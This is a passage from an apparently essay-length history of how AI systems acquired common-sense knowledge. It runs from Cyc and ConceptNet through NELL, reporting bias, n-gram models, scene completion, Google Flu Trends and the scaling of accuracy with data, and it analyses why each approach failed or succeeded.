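Project Halo was a more controlled comparison. Cycorp, the company that took over Cyc, encoded the same chemistry text as SRI and a company called Ontoprise, and all three systems were tested on the same exam. Cycorp started with by far the most general knowledge.

*Towards a Quantitative Platform Independent Analysis of Knowledge Systems* sorted the failures of all three systems into a single set of categories, designed to cover as many types of failure as possible and to guide repairs. It found strengths and weaknesses particular to each system, and some problems that all three shared despite Cyc's head start.

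The paper describes its findings as especially interesting in view of the "long history of assumed reasons for knowledge system failure". One of those assumed reasons is missing common sense, and step 3 of the coverage argument depends on that assumption. A program can also fail because its builders modelled the subject badly, or because its inference engine does not find an answer that follows from what it has. Until someone sorts the failures by cause, adding more facts is only a guess at how to fix them. But one would not expect common sense to help most in chemistry, because an exam question usually states what the student needs to know apart from the chemistry, and rarely depends on everyday facts such as that people have to be awake to eat.

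### Thirty million assertions

Cyc kept growing throughout this period. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a history based on archival research, puts it at about 30 million assertions, after some $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. That is about 30 times the entries, four times the money and ten times the work that Lenat and Feigenbaum had planned for in 1987.

On the face of it, adding knowledge to Cyc became much cheaper. The 1987 plan implied $50 per entry and 5,000 entries per person-year. By 1995 the team had written about 10,000 axioms per person-year. Liu's figures come to about $6.70 per assertion and 15,000 assertions per person-year, or one every eight minutes of a 2,000-hour working year.

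The comparison is rough because an entry in 1987 was a frame, which could hold many assertions, and because the dollar figures aren't adjusted for inflation. Some of the change may come from better tools, such as KRAKEN, a knowledge-entry system that Cycorp built for another DARPA project. The later assertions may also have been easier to write. Recording that a company has an office in Denver takes much less thought than working out what a reader assumes about how news travels.

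The cost of an assertion also doesn't show whether Cyc was converging. To judge that, we would need the number of new common-sense entries per topic, which none of the outside studies measured. The most important prediction of 1985, that this number would fall, therefore remains untested. Cyc outgrew the 1987 estimate many times over, which suggests that the number did not fall as far as the team had guessed. But the total includes specialist facts for particular customers as well as general knowledge, so Cyc could have grown to 30 million assertions even if it needed almost no new common sense after 1995.

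Liu judges the project a failure because the breakthrough Lenat kept predicting, in which Cyc would learn for itself, never came. The essay also describes the project as very insular. Researchers elsewhere hardly used Cyc, those who tried it found it difficult, and it never performed on public benchmarks. Around 2015, as Cycorp turned to commercial work, much of the open information about Cyc disappeared, and Liu's research suggests that this was deliberate. Because few people were in a position to check Cyc, its lack of good results is weaker evidence against it than poor scores on hundreds of public tests would be.

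### Cyc at work

Cyc's defenders can point to paying customers. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic were among those who sought its help with tasks such as preventing terrorism, detecting insider trading and streamlining databases.

The Cleveland Clinic's system finds patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives an example of a query a doctor could type: "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window." A pericardial window is an opening surgeons make in the sac around the heart to drain fluid. The program has to recognise this as an operation, connect "bacteria" to the right laboratory results, and check that the infection came after the surgery. A search for the words alone would miss patients whose records use different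 wording. Cyc was also meant to show its chain of reasoning for each patient it selected.

According to Lenat, 95 percent of the assertions used in this system already existed in Cyc. If that is correct, it is strong evidence that one knowledge base can serve many purposes. SRI's figure was much lower, at 16 percent, but the two are compatible because SRI drew only on the top layer, while Cycorp could draw on everything.

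Even with 95 percent reuse, the clinic's system may have needed many additions. The other 5 percent would be 50 assertions if its answers drew on 1,000, but 50,000 if they drew on a million. General assertions about time, people and physical objects will also turn up in almost any answer, so they raise the percentage for every project, whether or not Cyc's medical knowledge was nearly complete. MIT Technology Review reports that the work involved adding new information to Cyc and building a new interface for doctors.

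Liu is sceptical of Cycorp's commercial work in general. As far as outsiders can tell, it relied on standard methods from expert systems, data integration and information retrieval, and customers could have bought similar services from IBM or Oracle. Liu found no sign that Cyc's common sense gave Cycorp an edge. The products may still have been good, as R1 was well worth its cost to Digital without any common sense. But if Liu is right, the company's survival is weak evidence about whether breadth cures brittleness.

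Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years and later became a Google Fellow, defends it on other grounds. He told Stanford Magazine that techniques rooted in Cyc, including ones for reasoning at scale, representing context and organising hierarchies, have touched most people's lives. Guha helped to develop some of these techniques, so he is not a neutral judge, but the DARPA program offers some independent support. Teams that had no stake in Cyc started from its general terms and found its treatment of time complete. This is a good argument that Cyc was worthwhile as research, but it doesn't show that a large enough stock of facts makes a program robust.

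### The melted statue

If nobody has told Cyc that a dog has lost a leg, it assumes four, which is at least a sensible guess. Other missing exceptions lead to absurd answers. Suppose that a system like Cyc has these defaults:

- A thing goes on being the kind of thing it is.
- Melting turns a solid into a liquid.
- Melting does not change what a thing is made of.

When asked what is left after a bronze statue melts, the program can conclude that there is now a liquid bronze statue. The same defaults work for a lump of bronze, which is still bronze after it melts, but a statue depends on its shape. If nobody has entered that fact, the program finds an argument for the liquid statue and none against it, so it gives this answer just as it would a correct one.

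A builder could add a rule that a statue stops being a statue when it loses its shape, but the program would still be wrong about a melted key or a sandcastle after the tide comes in. A more general rule, that any object people have made stops being that object when it loses its shape, covers both cases but also implies that a crumpled shirt is no longer a shirt. The general rule removes one class of failures and creates a smaller one, which someone has to anticipate.

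Cyc can show its reasoning, which should help people catch such errors. Anyone who reads that a statue has become liquid will see what went wrong, and a doctor who reads why the program chose a patient may notice a bad step. But the reasoning includes only the assertions Cyc used, so it won't reveal a missing exception. Showing the reasoning would not have exposed MYCIN's error in the cholera case either, because the fault was something missing from the reasoning. A doctor also sees no reasoning for a patient whom the program wrongly left out.

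None of the outside trials tested whether Cyc could recognise a question it could not answer. The marking scheme in the Persian Gulf trial even scored a wrong answer above no answer. For correctness, graders were to give one point out of three for a wrong answer without any convincing argument, and no points if a system gave no answer.

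## 1999 to 2018: common sense collected from volunteers and extracted from the web

Cyc's assertions were expensive because trained staff had to write them in a formal language. From about 2000, other researchers tried two cheaper sources, the general public and the web. Ordinary people already had the common sense that Cyc's staff were writing down, and the web held billions of sentences that people had written for their own reasons. *Volunteers Created the Web* (2005) treated web authors as volunteers too, who contribute common sense without meaning to.

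### Open Mind Common Sense

In 2000, Push Singh and others at the MIT Media Lab opened a website called Open Mind Common Sense. It was part of the Open Mind Initiative of 1999, which invited the public to help build intelligent systems. *The Public Acquisition of Commonsense Knowledge* (Singh, 2002) explains that the team considered using Cyc's language but could not expect the average visitor to learn it, so contributors wrote in plain English.

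Some pages had templates to complete, such as "A hammer is for ____". Others gave a short story ("Bob had a cold. Bob went to the doctor.") and asked for background. People replied that Bob wanted to feel better and that the doctor might have worn a white coat. Singh kept the free-form pages because templates alone might collect only the kinds of knowledge their designers had thought of. About a third of the first 400,000 items fitted none of the 90 or so patterns the team used to sort them. By 2004 the site had over 700,000 sentences from 14,000 people, an average of about 50 each. Human judges rated 75 percent of a sample as largely true.

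Singh used this kind of knowledge in a search engine. Someone might type "my cat is sick" when a search for a veterinarian would be more useful. The program combined the query with sentences such as "people care about their pets" and "a veterinarian helps sick animals", and after several steps it searched for "call a veterinarian".

One of its rules derives "I do this to my Y" from "people do this to their Y" and "I am a person". It uses this rule to infer from people caring about their pets that the user cares about the cat. The same rule would turn "people divorce their spouses" into "I divorce my spouse", because "people" in the English sentence could mean everyone, most people or some people. Cyc's logic has symbols that distinguish these meanings.

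### How a sentence becomes a relation

ConceptNet is a graph that researchers built from these sentences. Its nodes are short phrases, and each link between two phrases has a label such as IsA or UsedFor. Liu and Singh (2004), in *ConceptNet*, describe the process, which is roughly this:

1. One of about fifty rules matches the form of a sentence. "A lime is a sour fruit" produces IsA(lime, fruit) and PropertyOf(lime, sour).
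2. The program corrects spelling and reduces phrases to a standard form, so "apples" becomes "apple".
3. It merges duplicates and records how many times people stated each assertion.
4. It fills gaps by generalising. If apples, bananas and peaches are fruits and are sweet, it adds PropertyOf(fruit, sweet).

The assertion inferred in step 4, that fruit is sweet, conflicts with the assertions that a lime is a fruit and that a lime is sour. In Cyc, the sweetness of fruit would be a default, and the entry for limes would override it. ConceptNet has no such mechanism. Its tools give inferred assertions less weight than stated ones, which helps here but would not help if a volunteer had typed "fruit is sweet".

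In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus found several other losses of information in one small fragment of the graph. It uses the same form of link for a fact that always holds, that eating involves swallowing, and one that only sometimes holds, that a person is in a restaurant. It links cake both to being in the oven and to being eaten, without recording that these can't happen at the same time. It uses "cook" for a profession in one place and an activity in another. Davis and Marcus imagine a well-meaning robot fricasseeing a cook for its owner because the graph lists both cooks and cakes as "used for" satisfying hunger.

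Each ConceptNet link also joins only two phrases, so it cannot express a relation among three things. ConceptNet can record that a restaurant satisfies hunger and could record that it makes money, but not that the customers get the food and the owner gets the money. Cyc's team had moved from frames to logic partly because of this limit.

Liu and Singh had a reasonable reply. They designed ConceptNet to help software guess what a text is about, or that "chips" eaten with lunch are probably not computer chips, rather than to support careful deduction. Loose associations are good enough for this, and about 1.25 million of the 1.6 million assertions in the 2004 version were generic connections, such as the one between "wedding dress" and "veil".

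### How much the volunteers missed

Liu and Singh report a small test of an earlier version's coverage. Five judges each rated 100 concepts, 90 of which they chose themselves, and 11.3 percent of the concepts were missing. They rated the rest 3.4 out of 5 on average for comprehensiveness and found little that was wrong or nonsensical. But people asked for examples of common sense tend to think of stereotypical ones, as Liu and Singh point out, so the share missing in real use was probably higher. A concept could also be present without the particular fact that a task needs.

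A better clue is how often the volunteers repeated each other. Of the assertions that anyone had stated, 85 percent came up only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard tool in statistics, turns figures like this into the chance that the next observation will be something new:

chance of something new ≈ (items seen exactly once) / (total observations)

Of every 100 distinct assertions, 85 came up once and 15 came up more often. If those 15 came up three times each on average, there were 130 statements in total, and the chance that the next one would be new was 85/130. So after 700,000 sentences, about 65 percent of further statements would still have been new to the graph. This overstates the share of new knowledge, because "buy food" and "purchase groceries" count as different concepts. Even so, it is far from the convergence that Cyc's team had predicted.

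The gaps mattered less because of how people used the data. Students and researchers built programs that suggested photos to go with an email, assembled phrasebooks for travellers and completed words in text messages. *Beating Common Sense* calls such uses "fail-soft". A user can glance at a bad photo suggestion and ignore it, whereas MYCIN's advice on cholera could kill a patient.

### What ConceptNet added to word vectors

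*ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a graph that had grown to over 21 million links, with 36 core relation types. Wiktionary, a dictionary written by volunteers, supplied 18.1 million of the links, which mostly added vocabulary in many languages rather than common sense. All the other sources together, including Open Mind, online games and a public part of Cyc, supplied about 3 million.

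Speer and colleagues tested the graph by using it to adjust word vectors, lists of numbers that a program learns from text so that related words get similar lists. They give no accuracy figure for the assertions themselves. Their method, called retrofitting, finds new vectors q that minimise

Σᵢ αᵢ‖qᵢ − q̂ᵢ‖² + Σᵢⱼ βᵢⱼ‖qᵢ − qⱼ‖²

Here q̂ᵢ is the original vector for word i, and the second sum covers pairs of words that ConceptNet links. The first term keeps each word's vector close to the original, and the second pulls the vectors of linked words together, more strongly when the link has a greater weight. A word that never appeared in the text has no original vector, so its α is zero and its new vector depends only on its neighbours.

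The combined vectors matched human ratings of word relatedness better than the other systems did, including on a set of rare words. On analogy questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test, they scored 56.1 percent, compared with 48.6 percent for the best vectors from text alone and about 57 percent for the average college applicant.

The combined vectors did no better than ordinary vectors on a test that depends more on common sense. In each question, the task is to read four sentences of a story and choose which of two endings makes sense. People get nearly all of these right. The combined vectors scored 59.4 percent and the best vectors from text alone scored 59.9, compared with 50 for guessing. ConceptNet may have contained many of the facts that the stories required. But the method ignores the labels on the links, so a link recording that rain causes floods can only bring "rain"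 and "flood" closer together. As with Project Halo, we can't tell from a wrong answer whether the knowledge was missing or the program failed to use it.

### NELL

The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program at Carnegie Mellon University, started reading the web in January 2010. Its builders relied on repetition. The web contains many facts several times in different words, so a program that can't extract a fact from one sentence may get it from another. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, gave it 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which team plays which sport. Each came with 10 to 15 examples. For cities, the loop works like this:

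1. Start with a dozen or so known cities.
2. Find text patterns that tend to occur with them, such as "mayor of X".
3. Look for other phrases that fill those patterns in a collection of 2 billion sentences. These are the candidates.
4. Promote the candidates with the strongest support to beliefs.
5. Retrain on the larger set of beliefs and go back to step 2.

Three other components fed into the same loop. One extracted names from lists and tables on web pages, and another classified phrases by their form (a name that ends in "college" probably refers to a university). The last learned rules, for example that an athlete who plays for a team plays in that team's league.

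If c promoted patterns pick out a candidate, the pattern learner gives it a probability of 1 − 0.5ᶜ. A candidate proposed by only one component needs a probability above 0.9 to be accepted, so three patterns (0.875) aren't enough, but four (0.9375) are. A weaker candidate can still be accepted if a second component also proposes it. The idea is that if two components are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong only 1 percent of the time.

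NELL also learns its categories together, which its builders call coupling. They specified that some categories exclude each other, so that nothing can be both an athlete and a city. Known cities then serve as negative examples when NELL learns about athletes, and a pattern that picks out many of both is too general to keep. Relations also restrict the types of things they can connect. Mitchell's (2010) slides on the project list "X is the Tiger Woods of Y" among the patterns NELL had learned. A journalist might call someone the Tiger Woods of tax law, but NELL shouldn't infer that this person plays tax law unless it also has evidence that tax law is a sport.

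After 67 days NELL had 242,453 beliefs, and human judges put its precision, the share of beliefs that are correct, at 74 percent. Precision fell from 90 percent for beliefs added in the first third of the run to 71 percent in the second and 57 percent in the last. Each figure comes from a sample of 100 beliefs and could be off by up to about ten points, but the drop is much larger. NELL added roughly 8,900 false beliefs in the first third and 33,000 in the last.

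Carlson and colleagues also checked 14 categories and relations more closely. Ten of them grew more slowly in the last third than in the first, and all ten were still at least 80 percent correct. The other four grew faster, and three of those were less than 50 percent correct. The worst was card games, where spam from online casinos led NELL to add entries like "deposit casino bonuses free online list". NELL added 584 card games in the first third and 2,472 in the last, and none of the 25 that the judges sampled from the last third were correct. The number of new beliefs was therefore a misleading measure of progress in that category.

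### Cookies as baked goods

Part of the decline occurred because NELL found the easy facts first. The rest came from semantic drift, in which a program's mistakes teach it to make more mistakes. Carlson and colleagues traced one case in the category of baked goods:

1. NELL believes that cookies are a baked good.
2. Web pages contain phrases like "cookies are enabled in your browser", so the pattern learner adopts "X are enabled in" as a pattern for baked goods.
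3. The pattern picks out "persistent cookies", a kind of file that a website stores on a user's computer.
4. The component that looks at the form of phrases has learned that baked goods often end in "cookies", so it also supports the candidate.
5. With support from two components, "persistent cookies" becomes a baked good, and NELL learns from it in the next round.

The belief in step 1 is true, but NELL stored the word "cookies" without recording which meaning applied. Requiring two components to agree didn't help, because both had learned from the same ambiguous word and made related mistakes. The rule about exclusive categories would have helped only if NELL had already put persistent cookies in a category that excludes baked goods.

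People corrected very little during this run. They spent a few minutes on each batch of inference rules that NELL proposed and approved 92 percent of the rules. One rejected rule would have placed certain media companies' newspapers in New York. Nobody reviewed individual beliefs, and this version of NELL could not withdraw a belief once it had promoted it.

NELL's builders planned to add 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day. This could have been very efficient, because a person needs only seconds to see that "X are enabled in" is a bad pattern for baked goods. But NELL would first have to select which of its many patterns to have checked, which requires some ability to detect where its knowledge is unreliable.

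NELL had over 80 million beliefs by 2015, according to *Never-Ending Learning*, a paper by its builders. Most were candidates with weak support. Davis and Marcus put the number of high-confidence beliefs at about 2 million, and even some of those were flawed. NELL assigned 99.6 percent confidence to the belief that "Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch" was a scientist, and 100 percent to the belief that someone called Stephen had moved to California. Its coverage was also uneven, with 9,047 amphibians listed but no poems.

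Davis and Marcus got better answers from a crowdsourced knowledge base than from a web-extraction system when they searched each for things made of wood. Most of the crowdsourced system's top ten answers were sensible, such as "table" and "pencil". The web-extraction system returned some good answers, but also "this one" and "all".

### Reporting bias

A program that read every sentence correctly would still get a distorted picture of the world from text, because how often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it occurs. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme call this reporting bias. An extraction program called Knext found evidence 934,721 times that people can have eyes, but only 1,568 times that they can have spleens. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears nearly four times as often as "breathed", and people are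 described as late 15 times as often as on time.

Gordon and Van Durme also compared US crash statistics for 2006 with mentions of crashes in the same web text. Dividing one by the other gives the last column here:

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

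The web pages also discuss crashes from other years and countries, so the last column is only a rough comparison. Still, a program that used mentions to estimate frequency would calculate that plane crashes were about a third as common as car crashes, when there were actually over 50,000 car crashes for each plane crash.

This happens because people ordinarily leave out what their readers already know and write about what is interesting. They rarely mention that a man has two legs, for example. Cyc's builders were trying to fill this gap by hand, but their hand-coded knowledge could have the same gap. Lenat recalled that Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because the only people from that period in its knowledge base were famous.

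Reporting bias is a problem for NELL's assumption that repetition indicates truth. Repetition is fairly good evidence for facts about named things, such as which league a team plays in, and NELL mostly collected facts of this kind. It works less well for general knowledge. When judges rated 480 of Knext's statements, those it had found at least twice scored better than those it had found once, but further repetition made little difference. Collecting more text of the same kind doesn't correct the bias, because the new text leaves out the same things.

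Some sentences reveal what the writer takes for granted. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that a dropped glass often breaks. Gordon and Van Durme suggest looking for such constructions, though they don't expect this to solve the problem completely. Even in such constructions, unusual events are overrepresented, with far more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed".

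### ATOMIC and COMET

Around 2018, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI went back to collecting common sense from people. Their knowledge base, ATOMIC, covers everyday events, such as one person complimenting another. Crowd workers wrote what the first person probably intended, how each person would feel and what might happen next. Texts often omit these things, so asking people directly avoids some of the reporting bias.

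COMET, which followed in 2019, was a language model trained first on a large amount of text and then on such entries from ATOMIC and ConceptNet. It learned to produce an entry's second phrase from the first phrase and the relation. It could then write entries for events that no crowd worker had described.

COMET gives answers where ConceptNet's judges ran into gaps, but this makes missing knowledge harder to notice. A judge who looked up a missing concept in ConceptNet got no result, and so knew it was missing. COMET produces a plausible phrase for almost any event, even one its training hasn't prepared it for, so a user has to judge each answer separately.

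ConceptNet remained in use. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) drew sets of related concepts from it, partly because a language model's answers are not always reliable or reproducible. The results still needed cleaning, which included deleting duplicates and any concept longer than three words. The length limit would delete "take dog for walk", the kind of everyday activity that Liu and Singh had extended the graph to include.

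## 2001 to 2017: web-scale statistics and the "unreasonable effectiveness of data"

NELL and ConceptNet's builders turned sentences into separate facts for programs to use. Over roughly the same years, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation skipped that step. They counted how often words followed one another in very large amounts of text, and their programs used these counts directly.

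Halevy, Norvig and Pereira (2009) made the general case for this approach in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. All three worked at Google, which in 2006 had released frequency counts from a trillion words of web text. The text was full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences, and nobody had labelled its grammar. But it was a million times larger than the Brown Corpus, a carefully annotated collection from the 1960s, and the three researchers thought its size outweighed its flaws.

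### The case for memorising

Halevy and colleagues began by observing that programs had done best at transcribing speech and translating, although both are much harder than sorting documents by topic. They argued that this was because people translate and transcribe every day for their own purposes, so huge collections of inputs with correct outputs already exist. By contrast, people mark the parts of speech in a newspaper only when a researcher pays them to.

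They argued that, given enough of these records, a program does better by memorising specific phrases than by looking for general rules. Translation systems of the time consisted mostly of enormous tables of phrases and their translations, and builders added general rules only where they worked better than the table, such as for dates and numbers. Although the number of possible sentences is infinite, people care about only a finite number of distinctions, so for many tasks a billion or so examples would come close to "a closed set" of everything the program needs. This is step 5 of the coverage argument, with examples in place of facts and a rough figure for how many are enough.

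They also warned against throwing away rare events, because much web data consists of events that are individually rare but collectively frequent. This was advice about what data to keep, and they did not claim that a program would handle rare cases well. The warning is also hard to reconcile with the closed set. If rare events are collectively frequent and, as they also noted, people coin new words every day, a billion examples will always leave something out.

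Despite its title, "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" treated the interpretation of text as an unsolved scientific problem. "HP" probably means Helmerich & Payne in a column of stock symbols and Hewlett-Packard in a list of large technology companies, and writing the table in a formal language doesn't determine which company is meant. Encoding knowledge formally was also expensive, with Project Halo having spent $10,000 per page of its chemistry textbook.

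"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) suggested that programs could learn meanings from the web's hundreds of millions of tables. If two column headings rarely appear in the same table but always appear alongside the same other headings, they may be synonyms. Something with "passengers" and a "cruising altitude" is probably an aircraft, and a program can learn this without anyone writing a rule. These ideas were still a research programme. The paper argued that a trillion words could support a complete model for certain tasks, "if only we knew how to extract the ...". The Noisy Channel's blog post on the reactions, also titled *the unreasonable effectiveness of data* (2009), lists one reply titled "Strings are not Meanings". Gordon and Van Durme later found that people write about murder far more often than about breathing, so it was also unclear how much common sense the text contained.

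### "Then" or "than"

Some of the best evidence for the argument was already eight years old. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001), two Microsoft researchers who wanted a better grammar checker, tried training existing algorithms on much more text before inventing new ones. The task was to choose between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". The training data cost almost nothing, because the printed word in well-edited text is nearly always right, so one can hide it and train the program to restore it.

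Earlier researchers had used at most a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion from news, scientific abstracts, literature and other sources, and tested on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal* that they had kept out of the training text. Going from a million words to a billion raised accuracy from 96.2 to 98.8 percent for "then" and "than", removing about two thirds of the errors, and from 81.8 to 90.2 percent for "among" and "between", removing nearly half. Averaged over ten sets of words, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the text grew tenfold, and it was still rising at a billion words.

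One of their methods was almost absurdly simple. Banko and Brill, in *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, a companion paper, explain how it chose a word:

1. Look at the word before the gap and the word after it, and choose the option that most often appeared between those two.
2. If that combination never occurred in training, use only the word before.
3. If that fails too, use only the word after.
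4. Otherwise choose whichever option is more common overall.

With 10 million words, this method beat every other method trained on 1 million. That supports Halevy and colleagues' claim that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate ones with less. But the simple method, which had been among the best at 1 million words, came last among those Banko and Brill trained on the full billion. So the result supports collecting more data but gives little reason to keep models simple once you have it.

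Banko and Brill also sorted the remaining errors by cause, which Cyc's builders rarely did in public. They examined a sample of the mistakes that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57 percent, an informative word was present but had never appeared in the training text, so more text might help. In 42 percent, such as "It's like you're king of the hill," the nearby words available to the program did not determine the answer. More text would not fix these errors, because the program would still use the same few words. For this task, then, step 4 of the coverage argument holds for a little over half of the remaining failures, and the rest needed a different kind of program.

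The extra text also had to be labeled correctly. Banko and Brill trained ten classifiers on a million words, used them to label new text, and kept the examples on which all ten agreed. Accuracy at telling "among" from "between" rose from 81.8 to 83.4 percent with 10 million words, then fell to 82.5 percent with 500 million. When they kept every label, including the doubtful ones, accuracy fell to 53.2 percent. NELL had a similar problem nine years later, when its mistakes about cookies became training data and led to more errors.

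### N-grams and backoff

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or punctuation marks. An n-gram model estimates how likely a word is to come next by counting:

P(word | context) = count(context followed by word) / count(context)

In translation, such a model scores how closely a sentence resembles normal English. To translate a French sentence f, the system looks for the English sentence e that maximises P(e) × P(f | e). P(f | e) measures how well the two sentences correspond, and builders have to estimate it from texts that exist in both languages. A patent application by Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008) explains that P(e) concerns English alone and can be estimated from any English text, so builders could use the whole web.

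Counting soon runs into sequences that nobody has written. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word sequences, and most of them are rare even in huge collections, as Federico (2012) points out in lecture slides. The formula gives an unseen sequence a probability of zero, which would rule out every sentence that contains it. One remedy is backoff, in which the program shortens the context until it finds something it has seen. Heafield, in *Language Modeling*, another set of slides, uses the name Ugrasena, a king in Hindu epic, after the words "in the". With the simplest version of backoff, the calculation goes like this:

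1. The program looks for "in the Ugrasena" and finds no examples.
2. It drops "in" and looks for "the Ugrasena", which does occur. Dividing by the count of "the" gives 2.07 × 10⁻⁹, or about two in every billion uses of "the".
3. It multiplies by a fixed penalty for having shortened the context. 1Cademy's *Stupid Backoff*, a short teaching page, gives 0.4 as a value that works well. The score is then about 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.
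4. If "the Ugrasena" had not occurred either, the program would drop "the", apply the penalty again, and use the frequency of the name alone.

The method is called Stupid Backoff because its scores aren't true probabilities. More careful methods, such as Kneser–Ney smoothing, move some probability from sequences in the training data to sequences that don't appear there. In *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (2007), Brants, Popat and colleagues trained models on up to two trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks), with up to 300 billion distinct n-grams. As the data grew, Stupid Backoff's quality approached Kneser–Ney's.

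Later work suggests that the careful method was still useful. Buck, Heafield and van Ooyen (2014) applied Kneser–Ney smoothing to 975 billion tokens of web text, and large models of this kind improved translations by 0.5 to 1.4 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations usually reported out of 100. This smoothing required keeping sequences that occurred only once. The public Google release that Halevy and colleagues praised had dropped every n-gram that occurred fewer than 40 times, despite their advice about rare events.

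Backoff gets rid of the zeros by ignoring part of the context, and every n-gram model ignores whatever lies beyond its n words. In "The keys to the cabinet by the door are missing," a five-word model choosing between "is" and "are" can use only "cabinet by the door", so it will probably prefer "is". A larger n would let it reach "keys", but longer sequences are rarer, so the program would have to back off more often. *Infini-gram* (2024) used a trillion tokens of text, removed the limit on n, and used the result to improve neural language models. Even then, a long match exists only if someone has already written the same words in the same order.

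In principle, backoff could also warn users that a sentence is out of range, since the program can record how far it had to shorten the context. But Federico notes that new sequences of three or more words are normal, so a program that warned about each one would flag ordinary English. The score doesn't help much either, because a correct sentence about an obscure king and nonsense can both score very low.

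### Holes in photographs

Halevy and colleagues took another of their examples from computer graphics. *Scene Completion Using Millions of Photographs* (Hays and Efros, 2007) describes a program that fills a hole in a picture, such as the gap left by cutting out a garbage truck, with a piece of someone else's photograph. The program first summarises the rest of the picture as a list of numbers for the edges and colours in each part of the frame. Then it finds the closest matches in its collection, lines each one up with the hole, cuts where the join will show least, and blends the colours. The user chooses from the 20 best results.

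*Large Scale Scene Matching for Graphics and Vision* (Hays, 2009) reports that early results were very discouraging with ten thousand photographs but dramatically better with a million. The size of the collection mattered because the method matched photographs by a list of numbers that doesn't record what is in the picture. Two scenes with fairly similar numbers may have nothing in common. Only a very close match is likely to show the same kind of place, and very close matches exist only in a large collection. The final version used 2.3 million photographs.

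Hays tested the program by asking 20 people to judge whether each of 51 pictures was real. They judged 37 percent of the program's pictures real, compared with 10 percent for an older method that reused material from the same photograph and 87 percent for untouched photographs. The program did worst on atypical scenes, for which it had no good match. It also sometimes inserted half a person, because it had no information about where objects begin and end.

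Hays and Efros repeated the closed-set claim when they said the number of meaningfully different scenes was "not that large". But Hays also notes that although beaches and streets repeat, the exact arrangement of several moving people in a photograph may never occur again, so matching whole pictures will not solve all of computer vision. Whether a billion examples nearly cover a task depends on how fine a distinction the task requires. A patch of sky only has to look plausible, while a medical scan or a road junction may differ from thousands of similar ones in the single detail that matters.

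This program also had a better basis than the n-gram models for detecting when it was likely to fail, because the distance to the nearest photograph roughly measures how unfamiliar a picture is. The program did not use that distance to turn pictures away, so the user had to reject all 20 suggestions if none was suitable.

### Google Flu Trends

Google launched Flu Trends in 2008 to estimate from web searches how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like symptoms. Search data was available immediately, while the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) came out after a delay. The developers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the CDC and kept the terms that fitted best.

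In *The Parable of Google Flu*, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) called the first version of Google Flu Trends "part flu detector, part winter detector". With so many search terms and so few data points, some terms were bound to fit the flu data for reasons unrelated to illness. The developers had to remove searches about high school basketball, which is also played in winter. The first version then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

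Google revised the system, but its estimates were then too high instead of too low. They exceeded the actual level by more than 50 percent in the 2011–12 season, and early in 2013 the system estimated more than twice as many doctor visits as the CDC. From August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. A forecast that used only the CDC's slightly old reports had an average error about a third smaller than Google's. Combining the two sources cut Google's error by about half, so the searches did contain useful information.

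Lazer and colleagues thought a likely cause was Google's changes to its search engine. Google had begun to suggest related searches and to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" and "cough", which could lead more people to search for flu even if no more of them were ill. This is distribution shift, and the volume of data gave little protection against it. The system drew on an enormous number of searches, but they covered only a few flu seasons and came from earlier versions of the search engine, so billions more from the same years would not have shown how people would search after the change.

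The errors were easy to detect because one overestimate usually followed another from week to week. Regular comparison with the CDC's reports would have caught much of the problem, but Flu Trends' weekly estimates included no such check. A reader in 2013 therefore saw a precise-looking figure with no sign that the system had become unreliable.

### What a logarithmic gain costs

In 2001 Banko and Brill complained that researchers kept using training sets of the same size while the supply of text grew rapidly. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) made the same complaint about images. Over the previous five years, computers had become more powerful and models larger, but the largest training set had not grown. Sun and colleagues trained neural networks on 300 million images with labels from 18,291 categories, then tested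 what the networks had learned on classifying images, finding objects, outlining regions and estimating people's poses. Performance improved on every task, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training images.

A relationship of this kind has the form

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

so each tenfold increase in data adds the same b points. Banko and Brill's figures for "among" and "between" work out at about 2.8 points per tenfold increase. The first 2.8 points beyond a million words cost 9 million more words, the next 90 million, and the next 900 million. Even doubling everything collected so far buys less than one point. If the line continued, reaching 96 percent would take about 100 billion words. It might well flatten there, because if 42 percent of the errors on this pair are also ones that more text can't fix, they would hold accuracy to about 96 percent.

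Training on more data also takes more computing. The survey *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that one training run on the 300 million images took two months on 50 graphics processors. It also reports that other researchers found a logarithmic gain with Instagram photographs. According to the survey, the networks were too small to benefit fully from so much data. Later scaling laws for neural networks describe the combined effect of data and model size.

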